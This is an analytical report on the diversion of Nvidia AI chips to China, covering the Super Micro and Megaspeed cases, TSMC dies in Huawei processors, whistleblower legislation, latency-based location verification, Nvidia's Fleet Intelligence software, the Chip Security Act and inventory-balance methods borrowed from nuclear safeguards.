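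US chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. An H200 in Shanghai therefore proves diversion only once someone has checked that no licence covered it. A third borrower, Shanghai Longjie, pledged servers that Super Micro and Dell had built with chips of the H200's generation, and Bloomberg could not establish whether those shipments had US approval.

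Bloomberg also found a suspicious customs entry for a shipment worth $11 million that Shanghai Kezhan received by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The entry described the goods as "storage chassis", the housing for a storage server, but listed the product code for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, which is far too high for a chassis but about right for a server with H100 or H200 chips. At that price, the total works out to about 42 units, more than the 32 H200 servers Kezhan disclosed, so the two records can't be matched by quantity. The entry is good evidence that the goods were falsely described, but weaker evidence of what the shipment contained.

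### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of selling servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, so that it could pass them on to customers in China.

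Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* notes that exporters didn't need a US licence at the time to ship Nvidia's AI chips to countries like Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. An order that named Company-1 as the end user therefore looked lawful. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives faked the records showing Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

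The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants intended all of these servers for China. The total includes at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers that the defendants allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The announcement does not give a value for how much of the other $2 billion arrived there. News reports often describe the case as the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of servers, which is looser than the announcement's wording.

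The rush in spring 2025 was probably an attempt to beat the later-abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for Southeast Asia from mid-May. In January, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive that they needed to speed up the orders before 13 May. A seller's own books would show such a surge, though honest customers also hurry to beat a deadline.

#### Audits and dummy servers

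Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first drew the government's attention to Company-1. The earliest warning in the public account came from inside Super Micro. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

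The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025. In December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly preparing some of the same dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

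Press accounts differ over where the stickers came from. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* says the conspirators peeled them off genuine products. The Justice Department alleges only that Sun and the broker removed and attached stickers on the dummies and their boxes. Either way, an inspector who compared labels with a packing list could have found everything in order. An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen servers and used software to read their board numbers would have had a much better chance of detecting the dummies, since a replica has no working electronics from which to read a number.

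#### Who bought the servers, and what followed

The indictment does not name Company-1. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reports that US officials think Nvidia should have noticed the warning sign that OBON did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible. At the $264,108 unit price in the Shanghai customs entry, $2.5 billion buys about 9,500 servers, which at roughly 10 kilowatts each would draw 95 megawatts before cooling.

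Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, and that startups can use servers to secure financing and data-centre space. A buyer may order servers before its building is ready, but a supplier can still ask for the lease and the power contract and check them with the landlord and the utility. That would be a sensible precaution for an order this large.

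Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* relays a finding that the servers' final customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware.

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by 10 October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

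Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. It added in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given the ministry's inquiry only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

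### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says that its founder, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang), left in August 2025.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department began its investigation by asking Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia could find direct sales in its own books, but for indirect sales it would depend on what server makers and distributors had told it. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list.

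That list may not have stopped the supply. Reuters reviewed shipping records from the trade-data provider ImportGenius and found that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. One of the suppliers was Gigabyte's server unit, although Gigabyte won't say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Any servers that arrived in 2026 came at least six months after Nvidia's decision. Megaspeed might have ordered them before then, or bought them from a company that had them in stock.

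American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. It released her and barred her from returning. It is still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips were routed through Singapore to other countries but "did not even enter" Singapore. If so, Singaporean officials could examine contracts and declarations at home, but they would have to go abroad or rely on another government to count the chips.

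#### Counting boxes

Jensen Huang testified about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that he said Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed had blocked some of these efforts. Chips usually arrive inside computers, which data centres often leave in their boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. The Commerce Department's request for records a month earlier may also have contributed to that decision.

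In her opening statement at the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether or not he lied, his statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that Nvidia's inspection left some boxes closed. Counting closed boxes relies on their labels, so Nvidia could have verified every chip only if it opened the remaining boxes on another visit.

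Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking into the possibility. The Justice Department is also investigating.

#### Links to the Shanghai site, and the sums involved

Circumstantial evidence connects Megaspeed to the data centre where Bloomberg found the Gigabyte rack. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, has confirmed that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, though it describes their relationship as ordinary and limited. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project, which it presented as its largest data centre without naming the country. However, Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware there.

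The sums in press reports range from $270 million to "billions", partly because they measure different things. The Korea Times reports that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, a total that includes any it installed lawfully. Reuters also uses "billions", but for the chips that Alice Huang allegedly helped divert to Chinese clients. No court has tested that allegation. Using Chinese central bank records, Reuters could identify up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to her had used to raise money. Much of this equipment, though not all, was listed at the Shanghai site.

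An investigator could treat Megaspeed's total purchases as an upper limit on what it might have diverted from its own stock. The $270 million is an unreliable lower limit because it may include licensed hardware or chips that Megaspeed never owned. Narrowing the range would require matching serial numbers from the sales records to machines that have been found.

#### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export controls cover, and the department will refuse applications by default. Raj, in *Explained*, notes that the department based the listing on the risk of diversion. That is a lower standard than proof of a crime, so the listing does not settle whether Megaspeed smuggled anything.

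The listing's practical effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the department left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This seems the better argument for top-end chips, but it is less reassuring about weaker ones. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts complained that the listing took too long. By the time it came, Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for more than a year.

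### What Nvidia can see after a sale

Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any or broken export controls. He testified that diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and blamed a supply chain in which several companies handle the technology before it reaches a cloud provider or data centre.

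Nvidia sold the chips in the Shanghai rack to Gigabyte, which built the rack and sold it to the Malaysian customer. The rack then changed hands at least once more before reaching Shanghai Shuoyao. Nvidia's own sales records might show only the sale to Gigabyte. But Nvidia can ask its customers for their records, and they have a reason to cooperate because they want to keep receiving its chips. If Gigabyte could match the serial numbers within days of a news story, Nvidia could presumably have got the same answer by asking Gigabyte. It could also have made such lookups a condition of supply.

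Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked whether Nvidia knew its client and made a serious effort to avoid selling to shell companies. It isn't entirely clear who at Nvidia was responsible for knowing its clients. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export-control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

Nvidia has since promised to hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang, to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery, and to require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the chips' location and identity.

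### TSMC-made dies in Huawei processors

A serial number doesn't help trace a diverted die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, when it is inside another company's product. In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC notified the US government.

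A foundry can trace such a die by comparing its layout with the design files it keeps for each product it manufactures, then looking up who ordered the matching design. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the die matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. The original sale was therefore an ordinary order from a customer TSMC was allowed to serve.

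Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei denied that TSMC had made chips for it after the 2020 restrictions took effect. The reports did not establish how the dies got from one company to the other. A matching layout identifies the product and its customer, but not the batch a die came from or how many other dies took the same route.

The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That month, BIS also introduced extra checks for foundries, which make it harder to place an order on someone else's behalf.

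### How the cases came to light

The loan filings were the most useful public lead because the borrower had reason to describe the rack accurately and the lender had reason to record its serial number. But such filings cover only hardware pledged as collateral, and these surfaced about a year after the rack left Gigabyte. Future filings may also be less informative now that Chinese companies know foreign reporters read them.

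Customs data can give an earlier warning. A computer can search thousands of entries for descriptions that don't fit the product code or the price, as with the $264,108 "storage chassis". But the shipper supplies the description, code and price, and a more careful shipper would make them agree. Shipping records like those of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary are more useful for identifying suppliers to question than for proving that a particular server was diverted.

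Inspection is the only one of these methods that can confirm where a machine is, and its value depends on whether it is a surprise and on what the inspectors check. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers because they examined the cargo itself. Company-1 allegedly had time to prepare its warehouse for inspection. Labels are a weak basis for an inspection. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on its shipments with those of a fake company.

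A teardown works even if a chip has been relabelled, because the evidence is in the circuits. But someone has to obtain the product and destroy it, and the foundry and the designer may be the only ones who can say who ordered the part. Teardowns make most sense for a new processor of uncertain origin, and would be a wasteful way to check a warehouse full of servers.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

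None of these records shows what the people involved knew or intended. An employee who has been told to change a label or draw up a false lease does know this and can report it while the servers are still in the warehouse, but may lose their job for doing so.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the money collected, or $10 million to $30 million if a $100 million fine were collected in full. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days.

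The bill would also require BIS to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days of enactment and would ban employers from dismissing or harassing people who lawfully report violations, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Federal employees could not claim rewards for doing their jobs. The rewards would come from export-control fines, so the programme would need no new funding.

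The rewards would work best against companies that can pay. An employee of a large American manufacturer could expect a share of a substantial fine. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who exposes a shell company might get nothing, because the shell may have no assets and its owners may be beyond the reach of US courts. That worker may have seen the chips leave, but American anti-retaliation rules would also be hard to enforce on their behalf. A modest fixed payment for information that leads to the recovery of chips would help such workers, even if nobody collects a fine.

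The whistleblower bill was not law as of 4 December 2026. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version a year earlier, according to *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* (Edwards, 2025), but there was no sign of a House vote on the Senate's text. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip-control bills to the annual defence package, which usually passes. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The whistleblower bill may therefore need a separate House vote.

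## Checking a chip's location after delivery

The Gigabyte rack had left the company's possession about a year before reporters found it in loan papers. Location verification is meant to shorten that delay by checking where a chip is after delivery, either by inspection or by timing its replies to servers at known places. The timing method requires no site visit and doesn't rely on GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS is poorly suited to data centres because walls often block satellite signals and a cheater can fake them.

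### Timing a reply

The method is attestation with a timer. It relies on "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the result.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives, checks the signature, and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

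The last step works because no signal travels faster than light, and the message has to go there and back:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km in a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there takes at least 25 ms, whatever the chip's holder does to the software. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km away, so the 10 ms reply rules it out too.

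A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because it could also have come from Bangkok or Jakarta, which are both about 1,200 km from Kuala Lumpur. To tell Malaysia from its neighbours, the verifier needs a closer landmark and a faster reply. A 2 ms reply puts the chip inside a circle with a radius of 300 km around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

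Real replies are slower than the formula's minimum. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables don't run in straight lines, so a reply from Shanghai would probably take 40 ms or more. A verifier could assume the slower speed, which would shrink the radius from 1,500 km to 1,000 km. But a smuggler could then make a chip look closer than it is by using a microwave radio link, whose signals travel at nearly the full speed of light. Each millisecond the chip spends computing the signature also adds 150 km to the radius.

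A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's secret key was inside the circle at that moment. Passing the messages through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help a smuggler in Shanghai, because the detour only adds time. Copying the key would help, since a small device in Malaysia could then reply in place of a chip running in China. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents put the key on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialised tools might still extract it, but each chip should have its own key, so they would have to repeat the work for every chip they moved.

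### Slow and missing replies

A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur may take 30 ms to reply because the network is congested or the chip is busy. That gives a radius of 4,500 km, which includes Shanghai. Beyond about 134 ms, the circle covers the whole Earth, so the reply can't rule out any location. The obvious remedy is to send many challenges and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only make a chip look further away.

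A smuggler might delay replies to obscure the chip's location. AI Frontiers argues that this would backfire because an implausibly wide range of possible locations would itself be suspicious. This argument is convincing for a chip that replied within 3 ms every day for six months and then began to take 80 ms, but less so for one in a new data centre with a poor connection, where slow replies may be normal.

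Missing replies are even harder to interpret. The chip may be broken, switched off, behind a firewall or still in its box. It may also be in Shanghai on a network with no outside connection, where it could still be used to train a model. The landmark server's records can't distinguish between these cases, so somebody has to ask the operator and, if the answer is poor, visit the site.

The method is also much better at clearing an honest operator than at locating a smuggled chip, because proving that a chip is in China is harder than proving that it is not. Suppose a diverted chip in Shanghai does go online and respond to a server in Seoul within 6 ms. That places it within 900 km of Seoul, but this circle includes all of South Korea and part of Japan as well as Shanghai. Timings from several servers prove diversion only if the area where their circles overlap lies entirely inside places where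 the chip isn't allowed.

### Tests and costs

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing. This is good evidence that location verification can work on existing chips, but the article doesn't give the accuracy or the number of servers, so it doesn't show how precisely the method locates chips in ordinary use. AI Frontiers refers to earlier research that found good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks.

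The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated that a location-checking system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy only about 47 servers at the price in the Shanghai customs entry. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers suggest the chips' firmware update might cost less than a million dollars, and by one IAPS estimate the roll-out could take as little as six months. Renting landmark servers from cloud companies would be cheaper still, but the verifier would then depend on those companies to report each server's location truthfully.

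### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software already reports where chips are, although Nvidia built it to help data-centre operators spot overheating, faults and idle machines. Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent lets operators monitor things such as power use, temperature, memory errors, how busy each chip is, and whether drivers and firmware match across the fleet (NVIDIA, 2026). It also gives them an inventory of their chips across sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA's tracking software estimates a processor's location from this data and network delays.

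The agent only reads data and can't switch a chip off. It runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The operator controls the server that the agent runs on, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can audit it. A dishonest operator could therefore modify the code to send invented readings. If the readings were for Blackwell chips that didn't exist, the lack of valid chip signatures would expose them. An auditor would have less evidence for checking readings from H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips.

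#### Who gets the data

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia sees the readings. Nvidia describes an agent that streams data to a cloud service the company manages. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this lets Nvidia see if its chips turn up in a forbidden region. But TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware says, more cautiously, that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

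These statements are compatible if the readings are stored on Nvidia's servers but belong to the customer, and Nvidia has agreed not to look at them without permission. If so, an investigator could ask either the operator or Nvidia for the readings, and a US court could presumably order Nvidia to hand them over. Nvidia should publish the terms, since they determine whether anyone outside the data centre would notice a chip in the wrong country.

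#### The requirement of November 2026

Using the software was voluntary until recently. Early in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) must use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where.

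Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained how the location checks will work in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed a penalty for companies that fail to comply. Nvidia can refuse to sell them more chips, which would be an effective penalty.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count, which is a small number for an industry that makes millions of AI chips a year. The chips that most interest investigators are likely not covered. TechCrunch reported that the software cannot "unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Smugglers won't install the software's agent, and the system doesn't flag a chip as missing if it was never enrolled.

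The requirement should still make some frauds harder. If Company-1 had been required to enrol every server it bought, its alleged dummy servers could not have produced signed readings, and Super Micro's compliance team could have asked why thousands of new machines had never gone online. An excuse such as a delay in building the data centre might have worked for a few months. A front company that resold its servers before they were switched on would face the same question if Nvidia or the server maker compared enrolments with deliveries. The requirement would not make remote rental harder, because the rented servers stay where they should be.

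### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make such a requirement US law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version six days later.

The 2025 versions of the bill would have required a check on each chip's location. Later versions require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Commerce Secretary adds.

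| Version | Deadline after enactment | What the mechanism must verify | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 and draft of July 2025 | 180 days in May, one year in July | The chip's location | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location or tampering |
| House committee, March 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The final rule must require a report when a check fails to confirm that the chip has not gone there |
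| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same | The final rule may require such a report |

The new wording affects how precise a check has to be. Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder with credible information that an operator had moved licensed chips from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok would have had to report it, because the chips would no longer be at the location on the licence. A 10 ms reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would not reveal such a move. The later versions mainly require proof that the chips haven't gone to places like China, and a 10 ms reply is precise enough for that.

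The trigger for a report has also changed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that never looked would have had little to report. Under the committee's version, a failed check is enough to require a report, after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. This is better for tracing because companies also have to explain why a chip isn't responding. But the committee's version no longer mentions chips that go to the wrong user in a permitted country.

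#### Four ways to comply

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists the kinds of mechanism that the Commerce Department could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern.

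The second kind, which the bill calls an "attestation", is a statement from the company rather than one signed by the chip. The company would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the Act might lead to daily timed checks in Malaysia and a yearly signed letter in Norway.

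The June text would not direct the department to require a switch that disables chips remotely, or any location check that needs changes to hardware. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and does not apply to chips inside the United States. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed analysis.

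The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

#### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November, it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported at the time that the White House had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

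Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December. Eastland reports that the bills went into the final defence package with minimal changes, but as of 4 December Congress had not passed the package and its text was not public. It was therefore not publicly known whether the department "must" or "may" require reports under the final version. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline, the first mechanisms could come as late as December 2027.

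### The dispute over the Act

The main argument for the Act is that BIS has too few people to visit every data centre. A list of chips that have stopped confirming their location would help it decide where to go first. Supporters also argue that verification could increase exports, because Washington might allow more sales to countries with a smuggling problem if it could check on the chips afterwards. Under the June text, the department would recommend changes to export controls along these lines.

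The objection that the technology isn't ready was once serious but now looks weak. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry bodies called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility first. Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Petrie replies that the key is already in the chips, so Nvidia would only need to update their firmware. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster that the tracking was technically doable. Nvidia has now made tracking a condition for some of its own customers. The June text also includes the review that the industry requested.

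#### Security holes

Any new way to communicate with a chip might let attackers break into it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes this objection. Other critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications.

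The comparison isn't very good, because in a timed check the chip only signs a random number, and nobody gains access to the data it processes. The June text also rules out reading the Act as directing the department to meaningfully undermine a chip's security. But the firmware that handles these checks could contain mistakes, and a mistake in an update sent to millions of chips would be serious. That risk is a reason for outside experts to test the update and for operators to route all challenges through one guarded machine at each site, but not a strong reason to do without location checks.

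#### Privacy

Customers may not want a foreign government to follow their hardware. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timed checks would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". The checks would only place a chip within a 300 km circle, which supports his point about location.

Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a chip's location, including power use and activity readings. Such readings from thousands of chips could show when a developer began a large training run and how long it lasted, which would be valuable information for its competitors. If the department accepts Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism under the Act, it could address the privacy objection by asking for only the chip's identity, its estimated location and the time.

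#### Lost sales and Chinese suspicion

Foreign buyers might switch to Huawei or another supplier to avoid American tracking. When Transformer described this risk in 2025, however, Chinese chips were still far behind in both quality and quantity. The Secretary could also waive the rules if foreign competition became a problem. The risk will probably grow as Chinese chips improve. For now, a data centre that wants the best chips has few alternatives, and Nvidia evidently doesn't expect its own tracking requirement to drive the neoclouds away.

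In 2025, Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently prompted in part by the American proposals to track them. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no "kill switches" or back doors, and argued that both would be a bad idea. Timed location checks need neither, but this probably won't reassure Beijing, which can't easily confirm what an American company's firmware does.

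The commercial damage from this suspicion is hard to separate from that of the export controls. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there. The Act would put little of its current business in China at risk. It might lose Nvidia more business in countries that buy from both the United States and China and share some of China's doubts.

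### What a location log adds to an investigation

For an investigator, the most useful entry in a location log is the last one before a chip disappeared. Suppose a rack of 72 chips in Johor answers a daily check from a server in Singapore within 2 ms. It last answers at 09:00 on 3 March, misses its check on 4 March, and turns up in Shanghai in November. The last answer shows that the rack was within 300 km of Singapore on the morning of 3 March, so the investigator can start with cargo that left Malaysia or Singapore in the following days. With only an inspection every six months, the investigator would have had half a year of shipping records to search.

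The log also helps the investigator identify whom to question. The investigator can ask the operator on record that day who was on duty, who approved the shutdown and which lorry came. If the operator claims to have sold the rack in January, either the sale didn't happen then or the rack stayed in the area afterwards.

Investigators can also learn from when chips stop replying. Chips fail one at a time, so if 72 stop replying in the same minute, that suggests the whole rack lost power. The cause could be ordinary maintenance or a power cut, but if the operator's records show neither, the investigator has good reason to treat it as a removal.

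A log is only as reliable as the landmark server that made it. Anyone with the chip's public key can check years later that the chip signed a particular random number, but the signature doesn't prove how long the reply took, because the timing comes from the landmark's own clock. A log intended as evidence in court should therefore include the sending and arrival times, the landmark's location and the signed reply, and a second landmark should record its own measurement. Storage is not an obstacle, since at one kilobyte per check, daily checks on five million chips would take up less than two terabytes a year.

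The log would be most useful if it also showed who held each chip. Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary may keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end user, and may require companies to supply the information. This would in effect be a registry of exported chips, but it is optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should be compulsory. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about evidence is sensible, because if each company keeps its own log, in its own format and for as long as it likes, the company that lost the chips will often be the only one that can say when they were last seen.

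## Inventory counts and estimates of missing chips

A location log covers only chips that somebody has enrolled and that can still reply. An inspector must compare the site's records with what is in the building to find out whether any other chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades, and most of their method works for chips.

### The nuclear balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For the period between two stocktakes, its inspectors calculate a balance, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines in slightly different words:

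inventory balance = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − physical count

The sum in brackets is the stock that should be present according to the books. A positive balance means that some stock is missing, and a negative one means that the inspectors found more stock than the books show.

Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas. Plants have to weigh and sample it, and some of it stays behind in the equipment, so the measured amount rarely matches the records exactly. The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that reprocesses plutonium and 25% at a separate waste store. If a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, a discrepancy of 10 kg either way is unremarkable. A thief could take a few kilograms and hope the loss is mistaken for measurement error.

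A chip thief can't rely on measurement error to hide a theft, because people count chips instead of weighing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same material balance for American plants. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* treats any result other than zero as a serious problem at a site that holds only separate items, because either an item is lost, stolen or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is inadequate. The same applies to a data centre, where errors will be in the records, such as an invoice entered twice, or in identity, such as a different chip in the missing one's place.

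### A data centre's books

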